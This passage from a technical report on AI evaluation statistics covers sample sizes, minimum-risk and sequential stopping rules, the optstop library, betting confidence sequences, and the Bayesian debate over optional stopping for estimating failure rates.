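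Some methods choose items deliberately. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of selecting tasks for agents. When a language model picked the tasks it judged most difficult, 53.0% of the selected SWE-bench Verified tasks exposed failures in an agent based on GPT 5.2 Codex, compared with 27.4% under random selection. Choosing difficult tasks is useful for debugging, but reporting 53.0% as the agent's failure rate would overstate it by a factor of nearly two.

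Another of their methods cycles through task categories, taking the longest tasks in each category first. Using 100 of the 500 tasks, it estimated the same agent's success rate to within 0.8 percentage points and cut the cost from $225 to $47. Because the tasks are not selected at random, the usual variance formula does not apply, and there is no sound estimate of the remaining error on which to base a stopping rule. Selecting tasks at random within each category would preserve the coverage of categories and make the formula valid.

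### Turning a search for failures into a rate

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, designed a method to find serious failures. They replayed 824 recorded trials of an airline booking agent on 70 scenarios and weighted each failure by its likely consequences. With 50 trials, their method found 3.5 times as much weighted failure as spreading the trials evenly across scenarios. It also cut the share of trials used on scenarios where the agent never failed from 34% to 2.8%. They count those trials as waste, which is reasonable for finding failures, but passes are also evidence when estimating a failure rate.

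The evaluator can recover the failure rate by weighting each result by q/π, where q is the item's probability under the target population and π is its probability of being selected for testing. Hait shows that the weighted average is unbiased even if π depends on earlier results, provided the evaluator fixes π before each draw. If half the tests in the two-group example go to long items, 17.5% of tests fail on average. Weighting short items by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and long items by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 brings the average back to 10%.

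Reweighting can greatly increase the variance. If 90% of the tests go to long items, each result from a short item has a weight of 8. The variance of a weighted result is then 0.32 instead of 0.09, and at $100 per item n* rises from 72 to about 136. The stopping rule must use an S calculated from the weighted results. Drawing half the items at random from the population and the other half by the search method keeps every weight at 2 or less.

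Weighting cannot correct the estimated failure rate if some items have no chance of being selected. This happens when the evaluator always picks the hardest remaining task, because the easier tasks never enter a small sample. The evaluator then needs a separate random sample to estimate the rate.

### A benchmark with a limited number of items

So far the items have represented a large population. An evaluator may instead want only the model's average failure rate on a particular benchmark of M items. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) analyses a design of this kind, in which the evaluator samples items without replacement and the target stays the full-benchmark average. For a failure rate, the variance is approximately

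V_between(1/n − 1/M) + V_within/(nk).

The first term disappears when the evaluator has run every item. Under squared error with one run each, the benchmark's finite size lowers the risk by A × V_between/M. This amount does not depend on n, so the best number of items stays the same unless it exceeds M. With 100 items available at $100 each, and the earlier values of 0.05 and 0.04, n* is still 72, but the risk falls from $14,400 to about $11,500. Under absolute error, n* rises from 71 to about 89, because a given reduction in variance lowers the error more when the variance is already smaller.

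If the benchmark has fewer than n* items, repeats may be the only way to reduce the error. With 20 items, running each once has a risk of $13,500. A second run of each lowers the risk to about $9,800, and a third would not lower it further. But if those 20 items represent a wider population, the differences between items add another $14,400 to the expected loss, which repeats cannot remove.

The choice of target also changes the stated uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues found that an interval treating all runs as independent was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the 99 problems themselves. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error that makes the same assumption, although it conflicts with their own division of the variance. With 64 runs per question and a ρ of 0.6, that standard error would be about a sixth of the correct size for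 new questions.

Once every item is in use, the evaluator can also vary the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, to differences between items. Its budget plan therefore adds items first, and new prompt wordings only when the items run out. A plan that ran each item once with a single wording stopped improving once all the items were used.

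A few repeats can also show how precise a benchmark score is. Cheng and colleagues consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of every task agree, one run per task gives the exact average, but the evaluator can't tell from single runs whether they agree. They therefore run every task once, repeat 220 randomly chosen tasks, and use the number of disagreements to bound the possible error from the missing runs. In a replay of LiveCodeBench results, this gave narrower intervals than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6% at the same cost. The guarantee requires the evaluator to choose all the runs before seeing any outcomes, so it does not cover sample sizes that depend on the results.

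## Stopping rules now used in AI evaluation

AI evaluations do not seem to use minimum-risk rules, which set the number of items by weighing the loss from an error against the cost of an item. Three searches of a preprint server found no evaluation that did this, but they did not cover laboratories' own reports or the wider web, so one may exist. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on making benchmarks cheaper, also suggests this. The sequential methods it describes stop testing when a score is precise enough, when a comparison or decision is settled, or when a fixed budget runs out.

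Tools for AI evaluation fix either the precision or the budget, like most of the selection procedures that Chick and colleagues discuss. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the evaluator fixes the precision, checks the uncertainty after each question and stops when the estimate is accurate enough. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) fixes the budget and spends it on the prompts expected to reduce uncertainty most. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) sets separate prices for obtaining an item, grading it with AI and grading it with a human. It minimizes the total cost subject to limits on the probability of error, but does not put a price on the errors themselves.

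### A price on finding faults

*AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses prices to decide when to stop, but it puts a price on finding faults rather than on errors in an estimate. Each human label costs c, and each fault found in an image classifier is worth v. The tester starts with the images on which the classifier is least certain, so faults become rarer as testing continues. Testing stops once the share of faults among recent labels falls below c/v, which is 5% if a label costs $1 and a fault is worth $20. In the main experiment, this rule used 23.5% of 10,000 possible labels and found 79% of the faults.

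The rule calculates the recent share of faults from the last 20 labels, so the share can be below 5% only if none of the 20 is a fault. Limits from 1% to 5% therefore all stopped at the same point, though Shen and colleagues attribute this to sharp drops in the fault rate. Even at a fault rate of 10%, there is a 12% probability that a window of 20 contains no faults. In their comparison, waiting for 50 labels in a row without a fault gave a net value of 18,272 times the cost of a label, compared with 16,552 for the default rule.

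This approach doesn't work for estimating a failure rate. If the evaluator tests items in random order, the failure rate stays the same. An ideal version of the rule would then test every item if the rate were above c/v and none if it were below, regardless of how precisely the evaluator already knew the rate.

### How optstop works

Pilditch developed optstop at AISI as a free Python library that works with Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. The evaluator divides the results into groups, usually one model on one task, and plans a maximum number of items and runs. For pass-or-fail results, the procedure is:

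1. Test the items in random order. (Inspect can shuffle them, but does not do so by default.)
2. After each run of an item, calculate a 97% credible interval for that item's success rate. This is a range that contains the rate with 97% probability, given the data and the statistical model. Stop repeating the item once the interval is narrow enough.
3. At regular checks, calculate a 97% credible interval for the group's average success rate.
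4. If the total width of the group's interval is below a threshold, such as 0.05, stop testing the group.
5. If not, fit a straight line to the recent widths. If its slope is close to zero and the narrowing isn't speeding up, stop because more runs would add little precision.
6. Otherwise continue, up to the planned maximum.

The group interval comes from a hierarchical model, in which each item has its own success rate and these rates share a common distribution. If pᵢ is the rate for item i, the model is

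log[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)] = μ + σ_group zᵢ,

where zᵢ has a standard normal distribution. The results determine the centre μ and the spread σ_group, starting from a prior centred on a 50% success rate. An item with few runs borrows information from the others, so its estimate moves towards the group average. Pilditch expects 10 to 20 items to override a poor prior at moderate success rates.

As a safeguard against stopping too early, optstop multiplies the interval's width by 5 before comparing it with the threshold if the estimated success rate is below 1%. A threshold of 0.05 then requires an interval narrower than 0.01. The slope in step 5 must also be five times closer to zero. Pilditch designed this safeguard for capability tests, where one success in a hundred attempts can matter a lot.

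The safeguard applies only near zero, so it protects against missing rare failures only if the evaluator codes failures as 1, as in the earlier examples. An evaluator who codes passes as 1 gets no such protection when testing a model that passes 99.5% of the time. The software also keeps every item's rate between 0.25% and 99.75% for numerical stability, so the group's estimate cannot fall below 0.25% even if the true failure rate is 0.1%.

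### Savings and limits of optstop

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of score (pass-or-fail, ordered categories and continuous) with low, medium and high performance. Almost every setting had 200 items with ten runs each, or 2,000 trials. The software ran every trial and recorded where it would have stopped, so the shortened and full results came from the same runs.

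Stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials, and 59% to 84% where scores were pass-or-fail. Scores from the shortened runs differed from the full-run scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is small for a rate near 50%, but more than a tenth of the rate in the setting where about 5% of trials succeeded. Testing in that setting stopped after 318 trials, which would cost $31,800 at $100 each.

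The savings also shrink when the original plan is smaller, as Pilditch notes. The 318 trials are 84% fewer than 2,000 but only 36% fewer than 500.

In a separate simulation without early stopping, nominal 94% intervals contained the true population rate only about 80% of the time, which is a more serious concern. Pilditch attributes this to finite samples and to the model's indirect estimate of the population average. The simulation's settings suggest, more specifically, that coverage fell short because the intervals describe the average rate of the items already tested, so they include the variance between runs but not the variance from drawing those items. The two sources contributed equally to the error in the simulation, so leaving one out makes the interval too narrow by a factor of √2 and reduces the coverage of a 94% normal interval to about 82%.

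The same omission makes testing stop too early if the evaluator wants a rate for a wider population. In the main test, optstop stopped after 815 trials at a success rate near 50%. With independent items, an interval of the same width would take about 1,880 trials. An evaluator who cares only about the items tested can accept the smaller number.

None of the nine settings triggered the low-rate safeguard, because the lowest pass-or-fail rate was about 5%. So Pilditch tested it on simulated data, including a case with a nominal success rate of 1% and an actual sample rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, testing stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times the actual rate. With the safeguard set to a factor of 5, testing stopped after 910 trials with an estimate of 0.8%. With factors of 10 and 50, testing used 1,590 to 1,920 of the 2,000 trials, and the estimate improved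 only slightly.

But in this test, the safeguard applied to estimates below 10%, whereas the default limit is 1%. The estimate after 120 trials was 2.7%, so if the software compares that estimate with the limit, it might have stopped at the default setting before the safeguard took effect. The evaluator can raise the limit to 10%, but then the stricter width also applies to rates that are not especially low. At a failure rate of 5%, narrowing the interval to a width of 0.01 would take about 9,000 independent items, which would cost $900,000 at $100 each.

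The fallback in step 5 is also largely untested at its default setting. Pilditch's test allowed a slope 100 times steeper, and at the default the fallback would not have stopped any of the nine evaluations. With a check every ten items and a failure rate of 10%, the width would not flatten enough to trigger the fallback until about 7,500 independent items. An evaluator with expensive items should not rely on it to limit the cost.

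### Group sequential testing

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, adapt a method from clinical trials. The evaluator tests items in batches and checks the results after each batch. In an ordinary test at the 5% level, a difference counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Applying that limit at each of five checks would raise the chance of a false positive to about 14%. Stuart Pocock solved this in 1977 by using one higher limit at every check, chosen to keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%.

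For five equally spaced checks, Pocock's limit is about 2.41. Intervals based on it are 23% wider than ordinary ones, so reaching a given width takes about 50% more items. The evaluator must fix the number of checks in advance, and the calculation assumes independent observations and approximately normal averages.

Arviv and colleagues combine this method with six stopping criteria. An evaluator comparing two models can stop when the difference is significant, when it is clearly too small to matter, or when a useful improvement has become unlikely. For a single model, the evaluator can stop when the interval is narrow enough, when the score is clearly above or below a threshold, or when more items would barely narrow the interval.

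One study replayed stored answers from 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on about 14,400 questions from six datasets. Stopping at an interval half-width of 3 percentage points took about 15% of the questions, 2.5 points took 20%, and 1.5 points took about half. Beyond half, extra questions added little precision, because the overall score weights every dataset equally and the smaller, more variable datasets limit its accuracy.

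The 80% figure may be somewhat optimistic. Reaching a half-width of 2 points took about 30% of the questions in this analysis, but about 50% in another experiment that applied the stopping procedure to all the models. Pocock's correction could explain a difference of that size if this analysis used ordinary intervals.

In Arviv and colleagues' 1,000 comparisons between pairs of leading models, the method usually saved at least 60% of the questions when the scores differed by more than 2 points. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the full benchmark. The method could distinguish 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of about 1,200 questions, partly because it used more questions on close pairs.

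These results are for large sets of fairly cheap questions. Even after cutting the number of questions by 80%, about 2,900 remain, which would cost $290,000 at $100 each.

### Width targets compared with minimum risk

Suppose an evaluator wants a 97% interval with a total width of 0.05, the target in Pilditch's main test. With independent items and a failure rate of 10%, this takes

(2.17/0.025)² × 0.09 = 678 items.

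In the running example, minimizing risk under squared-error loss requires 72 items, at a cost of $7,200. Meeting the width target requires 678 items, at a cost of $67,800. For 678 items to be the minimum-risk choice, an error of one percentage point would have to cost about $51,000, compared with $576 in the example.

The implied price also changes with the failure rate. The next table uses the same hypothetical price of $100 per item and the same normal approximation, which is rough at a failure rate of 1%.

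| Failure rate | Items for a width of 0.05 | Testing cost | Implied price of a one-point error | Items for minimum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75 | $7,500 | $5,600 | 24 |
| 10% | 678 | $67,800 | $51,000 | 72 |
| 50% | 1,884 | $188,400 | $142,000 | 120 |

A fixed width thus gives a one-point error the least weight when failures are rare, even though the error then changes the expected number of failures by the largest proportion. The implied price also rises with the cost of an item. At a failure rate of 10%, it is about $120 for an item that costs $0.24 and $203,000 for one that costs $397. There is no reason for the harm from misjudging a model's failure rate to vary in this way.

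The problem remains with a wider interval. A width of 0.15 requires 75 items at a failure rate of 10%, which is close to the minimum-risk number. But it requires 209 items at 50%, where 120 would minimize risk, and only about 8 at 1%, where 24 would.

Width targets nevertheless have advantages. The evaluator does not have to put a price on harm, and a reader can check the result by looking at the published interval. A minimum-risk rule is harder to audit because a developer who wanted a short evaluation could choose a low price for errors, and an outsider might struggle to show that the price was wrong. The 72-item sample would also have a 97% interval about 15 percentage points wide, which many readers would find too imprecise, whatever prices the evaluator chose. A published failure rate may also inform many decisions, each with different costs.

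These advantages are decisive when items are cheap. At $0.24 each, 678 items cost $163, so there is little point in working out what an error would cost. At $100 each, the width target adds $60,600 to the testing bill, and the evaluator should be able to explain what the extra precision is for. The choice of width threshold alone can change the cost several times over. In one of Pilditch's tests, with 1,500 planned trials, optstop used 608 trials at a width of 0.05 and 117 at a width of 0.2. At $100 per trial, those would cost $60,800 and $11,700, and the method does not include a way to choose between them.

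Arviv and colleagues' diminishing-returns criterion offers a way to combine the two approaches. In their analysis, the evaluator chose the smallest worthwhile gain in precision, but prices can determine it instead. Under absolute error, the expected penalty is about 0.8A times the standard error, while the half-width of an ordinary 95% interval is 1.96 times the standard error. At the constructed prices, each percentage point of half-width therefore costs about $2,035. A $100 item is worthwhile only if it narrows the half-width by at least

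100/2,035 = 0.049 percentage points.

With this threshold, testing stops at about 71 items if the failure rate is 10% and at 100 if it is 50%, matching the minimum-risk formula. The evaluator still needs pseudo-counts, because a pilot with no failures would otherwise give a zero-width interval. But software that already tracks interval widths would need only a small change to apply a minimum-risk rule.

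### Other ways to save items

Early stopping is one of several ways to make evaluation cheaper. Ling and colleagues classify the others mainly by when the evaluator chooses the items. Some methods fix a smaller set in advance, using the content of the items, the results of earlier models or an easily obtained signal from the model under test, such as its confidence. Others choose each item based on the model's answers so far. Some run only part of a collection of benchmarks and predict the scores on the benchmarks left out.

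Ling and colleagues cite studies in which fewer than 20% of the items in widely used benchmarks gave results close to those of the full set. But methods that rely on earlier models' results need many complete evaluations first. Running 15 models on the 77 long tasks of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, for example, cost about $56,000 at list prices. These methods also assume that a new model fails in similar ways to older ones. When the new model is much more capable, random sampling can do about as well, according to Ling and colleagues. This is a serious weakness for safety evaluations, where the newest and most capable models often matter most. These methods also estimate only the score on the full benchmark, so, like repeated runs, they cannot remove the error that comes from using that benchmark to represent a wider population.

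Cheaper grading can reduce the cost without changing which items are in the sample. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, grade every item with an inexpensive automated grader and send a random share to a more accurate one, such as a human. They then use the differences between the two grades to correct the average. The best share to send is

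√(c₁M/(c₂(V − M))),

up to a maximum of 1. Here c₁ is the cost incurred for every item and c₂ is the cost of the better grade. V is the variance of the better grades, and M is the average squared difference between the two graders. For pass-or-fail results, M is simply how often they disagree.

Angelopoulos and colleagues minimize squared error within a given budget. The best share of items for a specialist to grade does not depend on the size of that budget, so an evaluator can calculate it first and then choose the number of items by minimum risk. In the running example, half of the $100 cost per item pays for model time and half for a specialist. Suppose an automated grader costs $1 per item and disagrees with the specialist on 2% of items. With c₁ = $51, c₂ = $50, V = 0.09 and M = 0.02, the formula gives a specialist share of 54%. The minimum risk falls only from $14,400 to about $13,900,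 because the evaluator still pays for model time on every item. If model time cost $1 per item instead of $50, the specialist would grade 11% of items, and the risk would fall from about $10,300 to $6,600.

The evaluator does not know the disagreement rate at the start. A pilot of ten items graded both ways would show no disagreement 82% of the time, and the formula would then set the number of further items for the specialist to zero. The evaluator should therefore add pseudo-counts to the number of disagreements as well as the number of failures.

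## Reporting the estimate and its interval after adaptive stopping

A minimum-risk rule produces a single estimate of the failure rate. It keeps the expected sum of estimation loss and item cost low, but its derivation does not control how often an interval around the estimate would contain the true rate. Readers of a safety evaluation usually want such an interval, and most evaluators would probably apply the usual 95% interval formula to the final counts.

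That formula assumes that the evaluator chose the number of items before seeing any results. If many evaluators repeated the evaluation with that number of items, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. This percentage, called coverage, can be lower when the number of items depends on the results. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), which tests agents in games with hidden information, makes the same point about checking a fixed-sample interval repeatedly and stopping when it looks good enough.

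### How much coverage can fall

In a constructed example, a model's true failure rate is 10%, and an evaluator with money for 100 items wants to claim that the rate is lower. The evaluator calculates the exact 95% upper limit after each item and stops as soon as the limit falls below 10%. This can first happen at item 29, if there have been no failures, and then at items 46, 61, 76 and 89, with one, two, three and four failures respectively. An evaluator who checked at only one of these points would make a false claim at most 5% of the time, but the chance of making one across all five is 11.5%.

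A minimum-risk rule is less dangerous because it does not depend on whether the limit looks favourable. Coverage can still fall far below 95% if the evaluator leaves out the protection against pilots with no failures and uses the textbook interval, the sample mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With a pilot of 10 and a true rate of 10%, 35% of runs stop without a failure. Their interval runs from 0% to 0%, so coverage is at most 65%.

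With one failure and one pass added to the stopping rule, the exact 95% upper limit at stopping falls below the true rate at most 5.3% of the time, slightly more than the nominal 5%. This figure comes from an exact calculation at the absolute-error prices, for true rates up to 12%.

An evaluator can make the same check for other rules. Yaacoub and colleagues give a recursion that computes the coverage at any true rate without simulation, working backwards from the last possible item. It applies to any rule that has a maximum sample size and depends only on the numbers of items and failures. If coverage is too low, the evaluator can use a stricter error level. Frey's rule does this for its 95% intervals, using 4.33% instead of 5% for a half-width of 5 points and 3.56% for a half-width of 10 points. These corrections hold only if the evaluator follows the planned rule exactly.

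### After 44 items without a failure

If one failure and one pass are added to the counts, a run with no failures stops at item 44 under the absolute-error rule. The chance of 44 passes in a row is (1 − p)^44, which falls to 5% when the failure rate p is 6.6%. An evaluator who had planned to test 44 items and check the results only once could therefore report a 95% upper limit of 6.6%.

Suppose instead that the evaluator plans five looks and wants to be free to stop at any of them. The simplest method gives each look a fifth of the 5% error rate, or 1%. The upper limit after 44 clean items is the failure rate p at which (1 − p)^44 equals 1%, which is 9.9%. The chance that at least one of the five limits is wrong can't exceed 5%, the sum of their error rates, so the guarantee holds whatever the reason for stopping. Bringing the limit back down to 6.6% would take 68 clean items, and the 24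 extra items would add $2,400 at $100 each.

The division can be unequal if the evaluator fixes it beforehand. Giving 3% to the first look and 0.5% to each of the other four lowers the limit after 44 clean items to 7.7%, but widens the intervals at the later looks.

The limit of 6.6% is nearly right for an evaluator who follows the minimum-risk rule. The limit of 9.9% also covers an evaluator who stops at one of the planned looks because a manager is satisfied or a deadline has moved. Outsiders can rarely tell why an evaluator stopped, which is a good reason to publish the 9.9% limit. Pocock's method divides the error more efficiently, but its interval has zero width when there are no failures.

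### Betting against every possible rate

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one computed after each item, with a stated probability, such as 95%, that all of them contain the true failure rate. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time and report the current interval, or resume testing later, without planning in advance when to check the results.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct such sequences from imaginary wagers. For every candidate failure rate m between 0 and 1, the evaluator starts a separate game with a stake of $1 and bets that m is wrong. One simple way to bet is as follows:

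1. Before each item, predict the failure rate as (failures + 1)/(items + 2), using the results so far. Call the prediction q.
2. If the model fails the item, multiply the stake by q/m. If it passes, multiply the stake by (1 − q)/(1 − m).
3. If the stake reaches $20, exclude m permanently.

If m is the true rate, the average multiplier is m × q/m + (1 − m) × (1 − q)/(1 − m), which equals 1. The game is then fair, so no betting system makes money on average. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of a fair game ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. The evaluator therefore excludes the true rate at most 5% of the time, however long testing continues. If m is wrong, good predictions tend to make the stake grow.

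In the game against a rate of 10%, the stake shrinks at first because the early predictions are poor, and after ten passes it is $0.26. By item 44 it has grown to only $2.29, so 10% remains in the interval. Excluding 10% would take 69 passes in a row. At item 44 the evaluator can exclude only rates above 14.3%.

The limit depends on the betting system. Betting the whole stake on a pass every time would exclude every rate above 6.6% after 44 clean items, as a single planned look does. But the evaluator would lose the whole stake at the first failure and could exclude no further rates. A more practical choice is to start with one imaginary failure and nine imaginary passes, which lowers the limit after 44 clean items to 10.3%, close to the limit for five planned looks. The evaluator has to choose the system before testing but can adjust the bets as results come in.

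Betting also works for severity scores between 0 and 1. The multiplier is then 1 + λ(X − m), where λ sets the size and direction of the bet and is small enough to keep the stake from going negative. The guarantee holds without full independence, as long as the expected result of the next item is the same whatever came before. Variants of one scenario break this condition if the evaluator runs them one after another, so the whole scenario should again count as one item.

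### The cost in width at 50 to 100 items

The table compares 95% intervals when the observed failure rate is 10%. The last row uses a simpler confidence sequence from *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how models work internally. The sequence applies Hoeffding's inequality at each look, with an error rate of 0.05 × 6/(π²n²) at the n-th look, which adds up to 5% over infinitely many looks.

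| Method | 50 items, 5 failures | 100 items, 10 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Exact interval, one planned look | 3.3% to 21.8% | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| Exact interval, error divided over five looks | 2.2% to 25.8% | 3.8% to 20.2% |
| Betting, one failure and one pass added | 1.6% to 28.8% | 2.9% to 22.8% |
| Hoeffding's inequality at every item | 0% to 44.7% | 0% to 35.9% |

The betting interval is about one and a half times as wide as the ordinary interval for one planned look. After 100 items it is about 20 percentage points wide, which is wider than the ordinary interval after 50. The Hoeffding sequence is much wider still because its width depends only on the number of items, so it allows for the largest possible variance even when failures are clearly uncommon.

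An evaluator who tests in two to five batches should therefore divide the allowed error probability among the looks at the data. The betting method gives a wider interval, but it is worth using if the evaluator checks after every item or if somebody else may want to add items later. With either method, the evaluator can let the minimum-risk rule determine the sample size and report the interval reached at that point.

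### Confidence sequences for language models

*CELEUS* (2026) applies betting to a fixed pool of test items to reduce the number that must be graded. The evaluator first runs the model, and usually a smaller one as well, on the whole pool. The method uses these outputs to roughly predict the loss on each ungraded item. It then grades items one at a time, favouring those whose predictions look least reliable, and uses the selection probabilities to correct for the uneven sampling. Grading stops when the confidence interval is narrow enough.

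The main experiments used six pairs of models on three sets of 68,000 to 128,000 questions, with 50 runs for each pair and a target width of 5 percentage points. The table gives the median number of graded items. The middle column is for a version of *CELEUS* that makes no predictions and chooses items uniformly at random.

| Question set | Standard betting | *CELEUS* without predictions | Full *CELEUS* |
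|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (topics) | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method needed 54% to 62% fewer grades than standard betting. The version without predictions achieved 62% to 82% of that saving, so most of it came from a better way of constructing the interval rather than from selection. In a test on the toxicity of free-form text, the full method needed 529 grades, compared with 745.5 for standard betting. That comparison may favour *CELEUS*, because its developers chose one setting after seeing which value needed the fewest grades on the same data.

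On simulated data, the interval at stopping missed the true rate 2.1% of the time, below the permitted 5%. The interval from an earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed it 16.1% of the time. Cer-Eval groups similar items, but it uses the same results to form the groups and to calculate the interval, and its coverage guarantee doesn't account for this reuse.

The saving, however, is only relative to another confidence sequence. An ordinary 95% interval of the same width, computed once at a sample size fixed in advance, needs at most about 1,537 items at any failure rate. Full *CELEUS* needed more than twice that many on all three question sets.

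Its assumptions also fit expensive agents badly. At the running example's $50 of model time per item, a pool of 1,000 items would cost $50,000 before a specialist graded the first one. The method suits cases where stored answers are plentiful and grading is the main expense. The interval also includes an allowance for using the pool to represent a wider population, which depends on the pool's size. With the settings in the experiments, a pool of fewer than about 3,500 items could not give an interval as narrow as 5 points, even if the evaluator graded every item. The estimate reported with the interval is unbiased at a fixed number of grades, but not necessarily when the method stops.

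*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* uses the records of earlier models to predict which questions a new model will answer correctly. It compares betting confidence sequences with a second kind that relies more heavily on those predictions. The experiments simulated a new model on 500 questions, with target interval widths from 5 to 15 points. The paper charts stopping times but gives no overall figure for items saved, and each realistic setting had only 16 runs.

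Choosing questions uniformly at random often worked as well as the more elaborate methods. Choosing them selectively can even slow the betting method down, because results from rarely picked questions need large weights, and large weights force the bets to be small. Betting also worked better than the rival method when the new model differed from the earlier ones.

The software version tests a finite grid of candidate rates, which, according to the paper, doesn't in general preserve the guarantee. The method can also draw the same question more than once, so 500 draws from a 500-question benchmark still leave its failure rate uncertain, whereas running each question once would determine it.

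### The dispute over stopping rules

Many Bayesians would regard all these corrections as unnecessary. Suppose that a model fails 7 of 70 items. If its failure rate is p, the probability of that exact sequence of results is p^7 × (1 − p)^63, whether the evaluator planned 70 items or stopped there because of a rule. A Bayesian combines this expression with a prior to obtain the posterior, the distribution of plausible rates given the results, so the stopping rule does not affect the posterior. For example, with a uniform prior and no failures in 44 items, the 95% upper limit is 6.4% under any stopping rule.

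*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) explains why the same holds for the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the results. Stopping at a convenient moment makes certain results more likely, but by the same factor under both hypotheses, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. The paper accepts that a frequentist who judges a procedure by its long-run error rate must account for the stopping rule, and calls failing to do so "no better than making up data".

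Frequentists average over repeated runs at a fixed true rate, while Bayesians average over models whose true rates follow the prior. Suppose the earlier evaluator with 100 items starts from a uniform prior and stops as soon as the posterior probability of a rate above 10% falls to 5%. If the true rate is exactly 10%, this happens in 12.4% of runs, so the frequentist complaint is justified. The Bayesian claim is also correct if the evaluator tests many models whose true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, because at most 5% of those that pass will have a rate above 10%. It can fail if the rates are distributed differently. For example, if every model tested has a rate of 10% or more, every favourable claim is false.

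In *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018) distinguish three meanings of the claim that Bayesian methods can handle optional stopping: the result does not depend on the stopping rule, the posterior is accurate on average over the prior, or the method controls frequentist error rates. They prove versions of all three, but conclude that performance in practice depends on the model, the prior and the purpose of the analysis.

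The betting system described above is an example of the third meaning. Its stake is a Bayes factor, the average probability of the results under a uniform prior divided by their probability at rate m. Excluding m when this ratio reaches 20 controls the error at every true rate, and gives an upper limit of 14.3% after 44 clean items. The posterior from the same prior and results gives 6.4%. The first limit is higher because its guarantee doesn't depend on the prior being right.

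How far to trust the posterior therefore depends on where the prior came from. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) argues that only someone whose prior adequately represents their beliefs can fully ignore the stopping rule, and that most Bayesians use priors chosen for convenience. A uniform prior on a failure rate is usually chosen for convenience, since few evaluators believe that a 90% failure rate is as likely as a 1% rate. Averaging over a prior can also hide poor coverage at particular failure rates, as Yaacoub and colleagues point out about their own method.

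A developer with good records from similar models can reasonably use the posterior for an internal decision. A published safety claim should include an interval with guaranteed coverage, because readers may not share the developer's prior and the developer may benefit from stopping early.

### What to fix before the first item

The guarantees above apply only to choices that the evaluator makes before seeing results. A written plan should fix:

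- The population of items, including the share of each category and the method of drawing them. Hait shows that one interval for a single fixed mixture is much narrower than an overall interval assembled from separate guarantees for each category. In a symmetric case with four categories, the second is at least twice as wide.
- The loss function and its weights, with the decision that they came from.
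- The pilot size and the size of any later batches.
- The protection against clean runs, such as one added failure and one added pass.
- The cap on items or spending, and what the evaluator will report if testing reaches it.
- The number of looks and the error rate for each, or the betting system if the evaluator will use a confidence sequence.

The weights need the most scrutiny because a low price for errors shortens the evaluation. At $5,000 per percentage point of error, a run with no failures stops at item 44, and a model with a true failure rate of 10% has a 1% chance of getting that far without a failure. At $500, such a run stops at item 14, and the chance rises to 23%. Both prices give a valid minimum-risk rule. The developer pays for the items, while other people may bear much of the harm from an underestimate, so the developer has an incentive to choose a low price.

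Choosing the price after seeing some results is worse. A developer with 20 clean items could justify stopping there by setting the price just below $1,080 per point. The developer should therefore publish the weights, or at least deposit them with an outside body, before testing begins. A published price can still be too low, but a regulator or customer can object to it and work out how many items their own price would have required.

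### What to report afterwards

A report should let readers check the stopping decision and apply their own losses. It needs:

- the number of items run, including any that the evaluator later excluded
- the number of failures
- why testing stopped, whether by the rule, at the cap or for some unplanned reason
- the raw failure rate
- any Linex-shifted estimate, on a separate line with the values of a and b
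- the interval, the method behind it and the population that it describes.

Suppose an evaluator uses the constructed Linex prices with one failure and one pass added, and the rule stops at item 74 after seven observed failures. The raw rate is 9.5% and the shifted estimate is 12.6%. A reader who saw only the 12.6% might mistake it for the observed rate. The betting interval runs from 2.0% to 24.4%, compared with 3.9% to 18.5% for an exact interval that assumes one planned look.

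The raw rate is slightly biased after adaptive stopping, which is another reason to publish the counts and the stopping rule together. Stating which population the interval covers matters just as much, because an interval for the tested items alone, like optstop's, is too narrow for a wider population.

Evaluators should report any departures from the testing plan. If they planned five looks at the data and took a sixth, the error rate is higher than stated. With a confidence sequence, the stated error rate still holds after the extra look, as long as the evaluators kept to the same betting system and the same population.
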